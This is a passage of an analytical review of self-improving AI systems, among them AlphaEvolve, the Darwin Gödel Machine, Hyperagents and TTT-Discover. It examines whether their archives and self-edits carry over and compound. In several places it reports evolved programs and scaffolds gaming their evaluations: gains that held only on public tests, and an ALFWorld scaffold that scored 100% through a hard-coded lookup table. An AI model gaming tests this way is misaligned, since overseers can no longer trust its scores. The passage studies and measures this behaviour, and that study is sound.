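The contest problems come with public tests, which the search can use, and private tests, which the organisers kept for the final judging. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 combinations of system and problem on the private tests. They counted nine that improved on both sets, nine that improved on the public tests but got worse on the private ones, and 12 whose private scores did not change. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points of contest rating, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

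The archive worked as memory here, preserving whatever the evaluator rewarded. In a third of the cases, this included features that helped only on the public tests. Gideoni and colleagues had found the same weakness in searches for agent scaffolds. The weakness concerns carry-over more than retention, since many of the gains disappeared even on new tests for the same problem.

### Stagnation within a run

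An archive may also do worse than fail to help. If it fills with the model's own mistakes, each prompt puts those mistakes in front of the model again. Lu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents*, call the result in-context evolutionary stagnation. Their argument, from September 2026, starts from Bayes' rule. Let A be an excellent program and C the material from the archive that goes into the prompt. Then

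P(A | task, C) / P(A | task) = P(C | task, A) / P(C | task)

The left side is the factor by which the archive changes the model's chance of writing A. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 20% to material containing a certain wrong idea in general, but only 2% given the excellent program. Putting that material in the prompt then makes the excellent program ten times less likely. The equation follows from the rules of probability and applies equally to helpful archives, so it can't establish whether the archive in a real run helps or hurts.

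Lu and colleagues compared independent sampling with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on a chip design task. A placement program moves a chip's components around to shorten the wiring while keeping their overlap below a limit, and the model had to write the function that sets the size of each move. With the small model Qwen3-8B and 16 attempts per chip, independent sampling ranked above both systems on average over 16 chips. It beat OpenEvolve narrowly, winning on nine chips and losing on seven. It beat ShinkaEvolve on 11 chips, and ShinkaEvolve produced no valid solution for five of the 16.

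In one recorded attempt, the components still overlapped too much, and the model's written reasoning gave overly large moves as the cause. Its program therefore multiplied the move size by an extra 0.95 at every step, on top of the usual 0.995. After 100 steps the moves had shrunk to 0.4% of their original size, compared with 61% under the usual rule, and the components stopped moving long before they had spread out. The run then produced more programs with the same fault. The best of 64 independent samples used the usual rule with mild corrections and met the overlap limit. Comparing one failure with the best of 64 attempts exaggerates the contrast, but the example shows a faulty explanation passing from one generation to the next.

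Lu and colleagues report a similar pattern with a second small model, Gemma4-E4B, except that OpenEvolve ranked ahead of independent sampling after one attempt and after four, and behind it after sixteen. On four tasks of writing code for graphics processors, OpenEvolve beat plain Qwen3-8B on two and lost on two. Even the stronger GPT-5.5 did better on 12 of the 16 chips when sampled independently than when used in Codex, a coding agent that revised its own earlier attempts. However, Codex differs from an evolutionary search in other ways, so its use of earlier attempts may not be the cause.

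These runs suggest that retention can be harmful. The evaluator correctly gave the faulty programs a heavy penalty, but the error recurred because the model had attributed their failure to the wrong cause. Lu and colleagues' remedy is to train the model during the search. The runs were short and used small models that had little knowledge of the specialised problems, so they don't show that a long run with a capable model will stall.

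### What AlphaEvolve has left in use

AlphaEvolve has had far larger budgets and stronger models than these experiments, and several of its programs have gone into service at Google. The simplest is a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines. A machine wastes capacity when it runs out of memory but still has idle processors, or the other way round. For each machine that could take a job, let c be the processor capacity the job needs divided by what the machine has free, and let m be the same fraction for memory. The rule that Novikov and colleagues published gives the machine a score of

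−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to at least 2, and they reach this minimum only when c and m are equal. The rule therefore favours machines on which the job would use up processors and memory in the same proportion. Take a job that needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free scores −2.5. One with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free scores −5.8, because the job would take half its processors and leave most of its memory stranded.

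AlphaEvolve developed the rule in a simulator, starting from the one Google was already using. Engineers then tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used and installed it across Google's data centres. Measured after the change, the recovered capacity averaged 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Testing on unseen data, a check that many of the contest programs failed, makes the result much more convincing than a high score from the search itself.

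A second program speeds up the training of Gemini, AlphaEvolve's own proposer. Training involves many matrix multiplications, which the hardware performs in smaller blocks. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing the block size, using half of a collection of real matrix sizes to guide the search and the other half as a test. The new rule sped up the code by 23% on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that this code had taken up about a twentieth of the training time. Novikov and colleagues report that the work took days, whereas engineers would have needed months.

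The best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice needs 49. The savings compound for larger matrices, because one can apply the new method to blocks within blocks. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices this way uses five levels of blocks and takes 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10% fewer. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for such schemes by gradient descent, and that program found the one with 48 multiplications.

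In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues listed many later uses of AlphaEvolve. Google's chip designers now use it regularly for the next generation of the company's AI processors (TPUs). In Spanner, one of Google's databases, it reduced the extra data written to storage by 20%. It also took two days, instead of months, to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, used it to run its models of molecular forces about four times faster.

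All these figures come from Google or its customers and are a selection of successes. The update doesn't include the number of failed runs or a comparison with independent sampling using the same model and budget. The list is good evidence that generate-and-select systems produce valuable code, but it can't show whether the archive was responsible.

### A stored product and a better searcher

Once the scheduling rule was in place, Google could have switched AlphaEvolve off and kept the 0.7%. The rule is a few lines of arithmetic that don't change with use. The same is true of the improved code that cloud customers receive.

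Products like these came from learning within a run, if the run beat independent sampling, but they don't make AlphaEvolve better at the next problem. A new run on database storage starts from the customer's own program and gets no advantage from an earlier solution for placing jobs on machines. By the tests used here, the production results are evidence of retention and probably of benefit, but they don't measure carry-over from one run to another.

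The matrix work is a partial exception. The evolved program is better at searching than the one AlphaEvolve started with, at least for finding multiplication schemes, and this part of the project improved on the best known results for 14 matrix sizes. In other mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues similarly found that early search programs were good at making large gains from a poor start, while later ones were good at refining a nearly finished solution. In both cases the improved searcher is a program in the archive, and AlphaEvolve's own search, including its frozen model and its rule for choosing parents, did not change.

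### The slow loop through the next model

The faster training code affects AlphaEvolve indirectly. AlphaEvolve finds an improvement, engineers check and install it, Google trains a new version of Gemini faster, and that version becomes the proposer in later runs. Improvements to TPU designs can contribute in the same way. One early change removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, although other design software independently found the same inefficiency at a later stage.

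The weights stay frozen during each run but change between generations of the model, so this larger loop is not a case of a frozen system learning. It also depends on people at nearly every stage. Novikov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the gains were "moderate" and that the feedback took "on the order of months". A 1% saving in training time makes the next model more capable only if Google spends the saved time on something that improves it, such as further training. Even if every generation saved another 1%, ten generations would reduce training time by less than 10%.

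A more direct route would be to train the next model on what AlphaEvolve has found, so that it could produce in one call what had previously taken a long search. In the 2025 paper, this was only a step to consider. It could have a larger effect than faster code, because AlphaEvolve does better with stronger models. But Gemini also improves between versions for many reasons unrelated to AlphaEvolve. To measure how much the slow loop adds, Google would have to train two versions that differed only in AlphaEvolve's contributions and run the same searches with each.

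## Self-modifying agents: whether gains carry over and compound

AlphaEvolve's discoveries can improve AlphaEvolve itself only slowly, through the next version of Gemini. A self-modifying agent, which is a program that uses a frozen model to edit its own code, can improve itself more directly. A change that makes the agent a better programmer should also make its next change better, and the test of compounding is whether this happens.

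In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible for practical software. For example, an extra tool might help or hinder a coding agent, depending on the model it uses, and programmers find out by testing it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The first agent is a frozen model with two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that views files or overwrites them entirely. The system tries to create one new agent in each of 80 rounds.

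Each round starts by choosing a parent from the archive. The rule has the same form as ShinkaEvolve's and favours agents with high scores and few working children. OpenAI's o1 then reads the log of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement in the style of a bug report. The parent uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to make this change to its own code, which produces the child.

The system tests the child on ten tasks and discards it if it doesn't run or can no longer edit code. Every other child joins the archive, however low its score, and the promising ones go on to more tasks. The tasks come from one of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent tries to fix reported problems in real Python projects, and the strongest agents attempt 200 of these. Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages, and the search uses 50 of the exercises.

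After a run of about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The successful changes were ordinary software engineering. One change let the edit tool show selected lines and replace a single piece of text. Another had the agent attempt a task several times and ask a model to pick the best attempt.

### What the comparison runs isolate

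Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one feature changed.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The SWE-bench scores are less reliable than they seemed in 2025. Epoch AI, on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), rates the benchmark "Flawed". An OpenAI audit in February 2026 found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 difficult problems it examined had tests that reject correct solutions. These faults affected every version in the table, so the differences between versions are more trustworthy than the scores.

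The third row is the most relevant to compounding. That version keeps the archive and the selection rule, but the starting agent makes every edit. In the full system, each parent edits itself with whatever tools it has acquired. The restricted version's scores rose early and then levelled off, 11 points below the full system on SWE-bench and 10 below on Polyglot. It produced a working child in only 26 of 80 attempts on SWE-bench, compared with 41 for the full system. One likely reason is that the starting agent's edit tool must rewrite a whole file to change one line, which gets riskier as the code grows, while later agents can replace just that line.

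So improved agents probably did make better edits, which is modest compounding. The size of the effect is uncertain. The gap on Polyglot is five tasks out of 50, and the researchers report repeated runs only for the full system, which averaged 40.7% over three runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

The version without an archive always edits the latest working agent, even if the last change made it worse, so it loses selection as well as memory. A version that always edits the best agent so far restores both and recovers about 17 of the 27 points lost on SWE-bench. The other ten points seem to come from editing weaker agents too. Twice in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, a child scored below its parent but led to a better agent. The table doesn't include a version that rewrites the starting agent 80 separate times and keeps the best result, so it doesn't show how far the system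 beats independent sampling.

### Moving the evolved agent elsewhere

To test carry-over, Zhang and colleagues stopped the search and tested the best agents on tasks they had not evolved on. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent and 30.7% for the agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent made a smaller gain on SWE-bench, solving 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. The best agent from another run, which used only Python exercises, did about as well in other programming languages as the agent evolved on all of them.

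This is stronger evidence of carry-over than A-Evolve's, because A-Evolve's new tasks came from the same benchmark as its old ones. It also answers the worry that o1, which sees a task's hidden tests when it diagnoses a failure, could have passed answers to the agent. Memorised answers to SWE-bench problems would not help with Polyglot.

The results for other models are mixed. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%. But the agent that had evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini barely helped the Claude models. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%, about three extra exercises out of 225 in each case. The starting agent had scored only 14.2% with o3-mini, so the search may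 mainly have fixed a problem that o3-mini, but not the Claude models, had with the original tools.

### An improver that can rewrite itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine never edits the step in which o1 reads a log and writes a request. Engineers wrote the instructions for that step with coding in mind, and *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies the step as the design's bottleneck. The design also assumes that an agent that gets better at its tasks gets better at editing itself. This is reasonable for coding tasks, but an agent that got better at writing poetry would not get better at rewriting its own program.

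A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the improver, called the meta agent in the paper, rewrites the program, including its own code. The first improver receives little more than an instruction to modify any part of the codebase. The improver cannot change the evaluator, the tasks, the frozen model, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing parents.

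Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times on two subjects together, paper review and robotics. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In robotics, it writes the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The reward must make the robot walk forward in the training task, but in the test task it must make the robot raise its body as high as possible, which requires jumping. The table gives median scores on the test tasks.

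| Method | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, instructions rewritten by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents whose improver never changes | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The starting scores of zero for paper review make the gains look larger than they are. The researchers acknowledge that the starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format. An agent that always gave the more common verdict in the right format would be correct at least half the time, so only the improvement from about 0.5 to 0.71 is informative.

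Hyperagents clearly beat the unchanged Darwin Gödel Machine, but their lead over the version with hand-tailored instructions was not statistically significant. On Polyglot, where the original instructions already fit the task, Hyperagents scored 34.0% on the 50 tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 38.0%. The editable improver thus did roughly what an engineer would otherwise do to adapt the system to a new subject.

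### Testing the improver on a new subject

A better test of compounding measures the improver separately from the agents it produces. Zhang and colleagues reserved a third subject for this, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs, stopped its improver from changing, and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader. They measured the gain in accuracy from the first grader to the best new one, and repeated the experiment with only one part of the hyperagent carried over.

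| Part carried over | Median gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the improver. The evolved improvers had acquired code that tracks scores across generations, and a memory of written conclusions that they consult in later rounds. According to one entry, generation 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, generation 64 was better balanced, and a new version should combine the two. According to a later entry, an over-correction had led to a 94% acceptance rate. Pelleriti and colleagues had suggested giving the model a list of what its ancestors had discarded, and these agents built something similar for themselves.

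This is the most direct evidence that a system with a frozen model can improve its own method of improvement, and that the better method works on an unfamiliar subject. But the first grader scored zero because of its output format, and the paper-review runs had started with the same fault. The transferred improvers came from runs that had already fixed it, so a large part of their advantage may come from that one lesson.

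A longer experiment, in which the improvers could keep editing themselves for 200 rounds, gave a weaker result. Those with earlier experience got a faster start, but the accuracy they reached (0.640) was not significantly higher than the 0.610 reached by those starting from scratch. The researchers write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". A cleaner test would give both kinds of improver an initial grader that already answers in the right format and compare how much each gains per round.

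*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) tested a similar idea on text-based games. One frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plays the games, rewrites the scaffold around itself and, in one version, also revises its strategy for rewriting. Making the strategy editable helped in games that were used in the search. In TextWorld the score was 40.0 with the original scaffold, 46.0 after a search with a fixed strategy and 65.0 after one with an editable strategy. In Crafter the three scores were 11.6, 36.4 and 44.6.

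On new puzzles of a familiar type, the advantage mostly disappeared. The editable strategy scored 0.98 on one family and 1.00 on another, while the fixed strategy scored 1.00 and 0.96. Scores this near the maximum leave little room for a difference, but the results were also similar on a third, harder family, where the editable strategy scored 0.36 and the fixed one 0.34. The largest gain typically came in the first of the five rounds. The improver may still have been getting better, since the easiest improvements tend to come first, but the gains showed no sign of acceleration.

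### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents that score well themselves, although a good programmer may not be a good ancestor. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that judges an agent by its clade, which is the agent together with all its descendants. For each agent, it draws a random number from the distribution

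Beta(κ(1 + s), κ(1 + f))

and chooses the agent with the highest number as the next parent. Here s and f are the successes and failures of the whole clade, and a larger κ makes the draws vary less. Suppose agent A solved 12 of its 20 tasks but its descendants solved only 20 of 80, while agent B solved 8 of 20 and its descendants 44 of 80. The Darwin rule would prefer A, other things being equal. The Huxley rule would usually pick B, whose clade has 52 successes in 100 attempts to A's 32.

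This comes close to selecting for gains that compound, because an agent that edits well should have successful descendants. But the descendants may also succeed because they inherited good code from an ancestor that edits no better than the others, and the count doesn't distinguish between these cases.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this rule but changes the evidence used for each edit. Earlier systems show the agent one failed attempt at one task. The new system can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, or an attempt at the same task by an agent from another lineage. Suppose one task depends on components 1 to 5 of the agent's code and another depends on components 4 to 8. If the agent fails both because of one shared fault, the fault must be in component 4 or 5, which leaves two components to check instead of five.

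With the same frozen model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) and the same budget of 200 evaluations, the Mendel system did better than the Huxley system on both benchmarks. On a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, the starting agent scored 68.3%, the Huxley system 73.3% and the Mendel system 78.3%. On a similar subset of Polyglot, the scores were 50.8%, 77.9% and 93.2%. The five-point gap on SWE-bench is only three tasks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few independent searches. Their ablations also hint that luck had a considerable effect on the scores. Without the comparison between lineages, the Mendel system scored 74.6% on Polyglot, lower than the Huxley system, even though the Huxley system lacks both kinds of comparison.

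The two systems differed more clearly when agents evolved on Polyglot were tested on other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, which is harder, the starting agent solved 16.7% of tasks, the Mendel agent 26.7% and the Huxley agent only 13.3%, so the Huxley agent's large gain on Polyglot didn't carry over. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the starting agent scored 41.7%, the Huxley agent 43.3% and the Mendel agent 55.0%.

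These experiments provide less evidence about compounding because they don't include a version in which the starting agent does all the editing. The researchers also introduced the new kinds of comparison, so people improved the improvement procedure and the agents then worked within it. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes another successor, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves a reviewer alongside the coding agent, so part of the feedback changes too.

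### Lucky scores, shortcuts and extra attempts

All these systems select agents using scores from limited sets of tasks, and Gideoni and colleagues had already found that searches for agent scaffolds tend to pick ones that scored well by luck. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows signs of the same problem. Its best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection but 30.7% on the whole benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the gain was nearly a third smaller on the whole benchmark.

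Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, tried to measure how much of such gains comes from extra computing time or shortcuts. They examined systems that evolve a scaffold around a frozen model, usually with a separate, stronger model as the editor. They compared each evolved scaffold with two controls. The first gave the original scaffold as much computing time as the evolved one used, for instance by running it ten times and taking a majority vote, to measure the gain from extra attempts alone. The second was the evolved scaffold with any detected shortcuts switched off, to measure how much they contributed. The remaining gain is an upper limit on real improvement.

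In the 21 cases with a significant gain, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%. In the most extreme case, a scaffold for ALFWorld, the text game about household tasks, reached a 100% success rate without ever calling the language model. It used a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found and fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning. The search had retained a lot of information about the game, but in a form that is useless outside it.

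Results were better on bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where more than half of the gain remained in every significant case. Even there, two scaffolds with no detected shortcuts or extra computing did worse than the original on new tasks, so a gain that remains after both controls may still not carry over.

Extra attempts can explain more than this average suggests. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared scaffold evolution with repeated sampling at an equal budget on 89 computer-terminal tasks. With access to each task's tests, the original scaffold solved 67.6% on its first try, averaged over three models, and the evolved scaffold solved 69.7%. Sampling five solutions from the original scaffold and keeping any that passed the tests solved 82.0%. That method needs tests for every new task, whereas an evolved scaffold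 can work without them, but the scaffold itself had improved by only about two points. Without tests, the evolved scaffold did slightly worse than the original.

Wang and colleagues found a different result in long games with unfamiliar rules, when the agent revised its scaffold separately for each game. The agent scored 80% higher on ARC-AGI-3, and 11% higher on another set of games, than when it revised its attempts within a fixed scaffold. These games give detailed feedback and leave more to discover, so a record of experience is more useful.

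The Darwin Gödel Machine did not control for computing time, although one of the methods it discovered was to make several attempts and choose the best. Simple shortcuts are unlikely to explain most of the gain, because the system also succeeded on a second benchmark. Extra attempts could still plausibly explain part of it, because they help on almost any benchmark.

### Ability the model already had

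Another explanation is that the first scaffold limited the model's performance and evolution removed that limit. Results from swapping in other models support this. With the Darwin system's starting code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% on SWE-bench, one point below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the evolved code, it scored 59.5%. Liu and colleagues report a similar reversal on the part of SWE-bench Verified they used. With their starting scaffold, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.0% and the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 50.0%. With the evolved scaffold, Pro scored 75.0% and Flash scored 66.7%. Neither search had used these models, so the new scaffolds can't have added to the models' knowledge of programming, but they let the models make better use of what they had learned in training.

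The system still learned. It found out by trial which tools and routines work, stored them as code, and performed better on new tasks because of them. But this explanation weakens the case for compounding, since a poor scaffold can cause only so many failures, and gains of this kind should shrink as the scaffold improves. Zhou found almost no gain on NetHack, a very difficult dungeon game, where the score rose from 0.0 to 0.2. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) adds a formal limit, arguing that a growing archive and an editable improver can't take such a system beyond what its fixed resources make computable.

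Most of the searches deliberately began with very simple agents, which left many obstacles to remove. One experiment in *Hyperagents* instead started with a transferred improver and ProofAutoGrader, a grader that experts had already built for the olympiad problems. After 200 rounds, accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601.

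## Frozen weights compared with updated weights

Self-modifying agents can rewrite almost everything except the weights of the model that does the rewriting. Some researchers also train the model during the search. Comparing their systems with frozen ones gives an idea of how much a search loses by keeping the weights fixed.

### Training during the search

In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed TTT-Discover as a way for a model to learn from its attempts at a problem instead of only making more guesses. "TTT" stands for test-time training, which means training a model on the problem it has to solve. The system keeps an archive, as AlphaEvolve does, and uses gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to propose solutions. At each step it picks eight stored solutions, has the model make 64 new attempts from each, scores all 512 and stores the results. It then adjusts the model's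 weights to make attempts like the best ones more probable. A run consists of 50 steps, or 25,600 attempts, and costs about $500.

The rule for picking stored solutions, called PUCT, gives each solution s the value

Q(s) + c P(s) √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the score of the best solution that the model has made from s, or the score of s itself if the model hasn't built on it yet. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive. T is the number of times the system has built on any solution, n(s) is the number of times it has built on s or its descendants, and c sets the size of the bonus for solutions it has rarely built on. Suppose T is 50. The system has built on solution A 20 times, A's best child scores 11, and c P(A) is 0.5, so A's value is 11 + 0.17 = 11.17. Solution B scores 9, the system has never built on it, and c P(B) is 0.4, so the system chooses B because its value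 is higher, at 9 + 2.86 = 11.86.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a search needs only one excellent solution. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

log E[exp(βR)]

where R is the reward for an attempt, E is the average over attempts from the same starting solution, and a larger β puts more emphasis on the highest rewards. Suppose a model could write safe programs that always score 5, or risky ones of which nine in ten score 0 and one in ten scores 10. The average reward is 5 for the safe programs and 1 for the risky ones, so ordinary training would favour the safe ones. With β at 1, the new objective gives the safe programs 5 and the risky ones 7.7. The system adjusts β as it goes, because a high value makes early training unstable and a low one gives too little signal later on.

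TTT-Discover updates its model's weights, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that the goal is "to solve this very problem rather than generalize to other problems". The trained model is only a means to that one solution. People who say frozen models cannot learn usually mean that these models don't carry over what they gain on one problem to others, and TTT-Discover is not designed to do that either.

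### The same model with and without training

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b with 25,600 attempts in two other ways, by sampling independently and by using the model as the proposer in OpenEvolve. The table also includes AlphaEvolve's best published results, which came from Gemini models.

| Method | Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) |
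|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 25,600 | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |

With the same model, training gave the best result on all three problems. On the overlap problem, however, independent sampling beat OpenEvolve and AlphaEvolve, and it achieved three-eighths of TTT-Discover's improvement over AlphaEvolve without an archive or any training. AlphaEvolve still leads on the second autocorrelation inequality. It used different frozen models, and its users had suggested some mathematical methods, whereas nobody intervened in the TTT-Discover runs.

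Prompt length probably hurt OpenEvolve's results and explains part of the gap between it and TTT-Discover. OpenEvolve's prompts grow very long during a run, and gpt-oss-120b had room for only 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words), including its reasoning. The limit cut off many attempts before the model had finished its answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn about this problem but left the prompts unchanged to test OpenEvolve faithfully.

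The differences were much larger in a contest to write fast graphics-processor code for TriMul, an operation used in the protein-folding program AlphaFold. The table gives running times in microseconds on four chips.

| Method | H100 | A100 | B200 | MI300X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human entry | 1,371 | 4,532 | 1,039 | 2,516 |
| Best of 25,600 | 5,390 | 9,220 | 3,255 | 4,902 |
| TTT-Discover | 1,161 | 2,198 | 914 | 1,556 |

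The system timed its programs only on the H100 during the search, so the results on the other three chips show that the winning program wasn't narrowly fitted to the test. In a second, similar contest, TTT-Discover beat independent sampling but not the best human entry.

Elsewhere training made less difference. In one task, the systems wrote programs to remove measurement noise from counts of gene activity in single cells. On two datasets that the search hadn't used, independent sampling scored 0.62 and 0.65, OpenEvolve 0.70 and 0.71, and TTT-Discover 0.71 and 0.73. OpenEvolve achieved most of TTT-Discover's improvement over independent sampling with frozen weights, even though its attempts were truncated. In a past programming contest about scheduling, TTT-Discover's program scored 848.41 million points and would have won. An earlier system, ALE-Agent, had scored 848.37 million by calling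 commercial models from Google and OpenAI, while the best of 25,600 independent samples from gpt-oss-120b scored 772 million.

### Removing the training or the archive

TTT-Discover beats independent sampling by adding an archive and training, but the results so far don't show how much each contributes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the two separately on TriMul, holding the number of attempts constant. Their times come from their own test machine, so they differ slightly from the official times above.

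| Training | Reuse of stored programs | Best time on H100 (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| TTT-Discover's objective | PUCT | 1,203 |
| TTT-Discover's objective | Simpler rule | 1,329 |
| Same objective with β fixed | PUCT | 1,484 |
| Ordinary average reward | PUCT | 1,986 |
| None | PUCT | 2,061 |
| TTT-Discover's objective | None | 5,274 |
| Ordinary average reward | None | 5,329 |
| None | None | 5,352 |

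The archive accounted for most of the improvement. Adding it to the frozen model cut the best time by 61%, from 5,352 to 2,061 microseconds, while adding training without an archive cut it by 1.5%. Once the archive was in place, training with the special objective cut the time by another 42%, but ordinary reinforcement learning cut it by less than 4%, to 1,986 microseconds.

This is some of the clearest evidence that an archive can pass the test of benefit. The model and the budget were the same, and the run was far longer than those in which simple sampling had done about as well as evolutionary search. In the researchers' analogy, a student who keeps every draft but internalises nothing did much better than one who studies each attempt but must start again from a blank page.

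The experiment covers one task and reports the best program from a single run of each version. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that an early lucky program helped the simpler reuse rule. Because PUCT both keeps a record and chooses by score, the experiment can't separate their effects. Fast processor code may also suit an archive particularly well, because a programmer can speed it up through many separate changes. One result favours training. With the archive but no training, the average and best scores stopped improving during the run, while the full system's attempts kept getting better. The comparison holds the number of attempts equal, but doesn't count the extra computation that training needs.

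### What training carries to other tasks

In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) ran the same search loop with and without training, using two small open models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion weights. Each step produced 512 programs. They repeated each setting three times. They also ran the frozen models for longer, with three times as many steps for the smaller model and about one and a half times as many for the larger. The table gives average scores.

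| Task and model | Better | Trained | Frozen, same steps | Frozen, more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing, 1.5B | higher | 2.350 | 2.027 | 2.099 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality, 1.5B | lower | 1.641 | 1.683 | 1.677 |
| Largest determinant, 1.5B | higher | 0.481 | 0.326 | 0.492 |
| Circle packing, 8B | higher | 2.63598 | 2.63542 | 2.63595 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality, 8B | lower | 1.521 | 1.550 | 1.549 |
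| Largest determinant, 8B | higher | 0.570 | 0.550 | 0.552 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality, 8B | higher | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.942 |

Training improved results in every comparison at an equal number of steps, and it helped the weaker model most. Giving the frozen models more steps usually did little to close the gap, although on the determinant task the small frozen model eventually overtook the trained one on average. Even without training, the 8-billion-weight model's best run packed circles slightly better than AlphaEvolve had with Gemini.

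Wang and colleagues also trained a model without an archive, starting every attempt from the original program. This model did worse than the frozen model with an archive, which agrees with the TriMul experiment. They argue that a model almost never writes an advanced program in one attempt, so training that always starts from the original program has hardly any successes to reinforce.

The frozen loop needed long runs to make much progress with the 1.5-billion-weight model. OpenEvolve raised the circle-packing score from 0.96 to only 1.10 with its first 512 programs, but to 2.13 with 307,200. An archive of 70 programs gave faster progress at first, because the system returned to its best programs more often, but progress then nearly stopped. An archive of 10,000 did better in long runs because it preserved more variety. Some of the stagnation in frozen searches may therefore come from small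 archives.

Wang and colleagues tested what the weights had acquired by freezing a model that had trained on circle packing for 150 steps and using it in new searches. It improved circle-packing programs faster than the original model did. It also beat the original on average on problems it had never seen, and it often matched models that had trained on those problems. The model seems to have learned something general about improving programs. By the four tests, this is carry-over with at least a hint of compounding, because the skill that carried over was skill at making improvements.

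ThetaEvolve tested whether the small model's gain in skill on the third autocorrelation inequality came only from learning to write its edits in the required format, a kind of learning that inflated some of the results for Hyperagents. When rewarded for well-formed edits alone, the model averaged 1.678, no better than the frozen model's 1.677, so format doesn't explain the gain on this problem.

Transfer between problems is an advantage of updated weights over the archives in ordinary search loops, since an archive of circle-packing programs would be little help with an autocorrelation problem. The advantage is smaller over systems that also store methods, as the Hyperagents improvers did. It's also unclear how much a leading model would gain, because it may already know what the 1.5-billion-weight model had to learn about revising code.

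### Prompts and weights on a series of tasks

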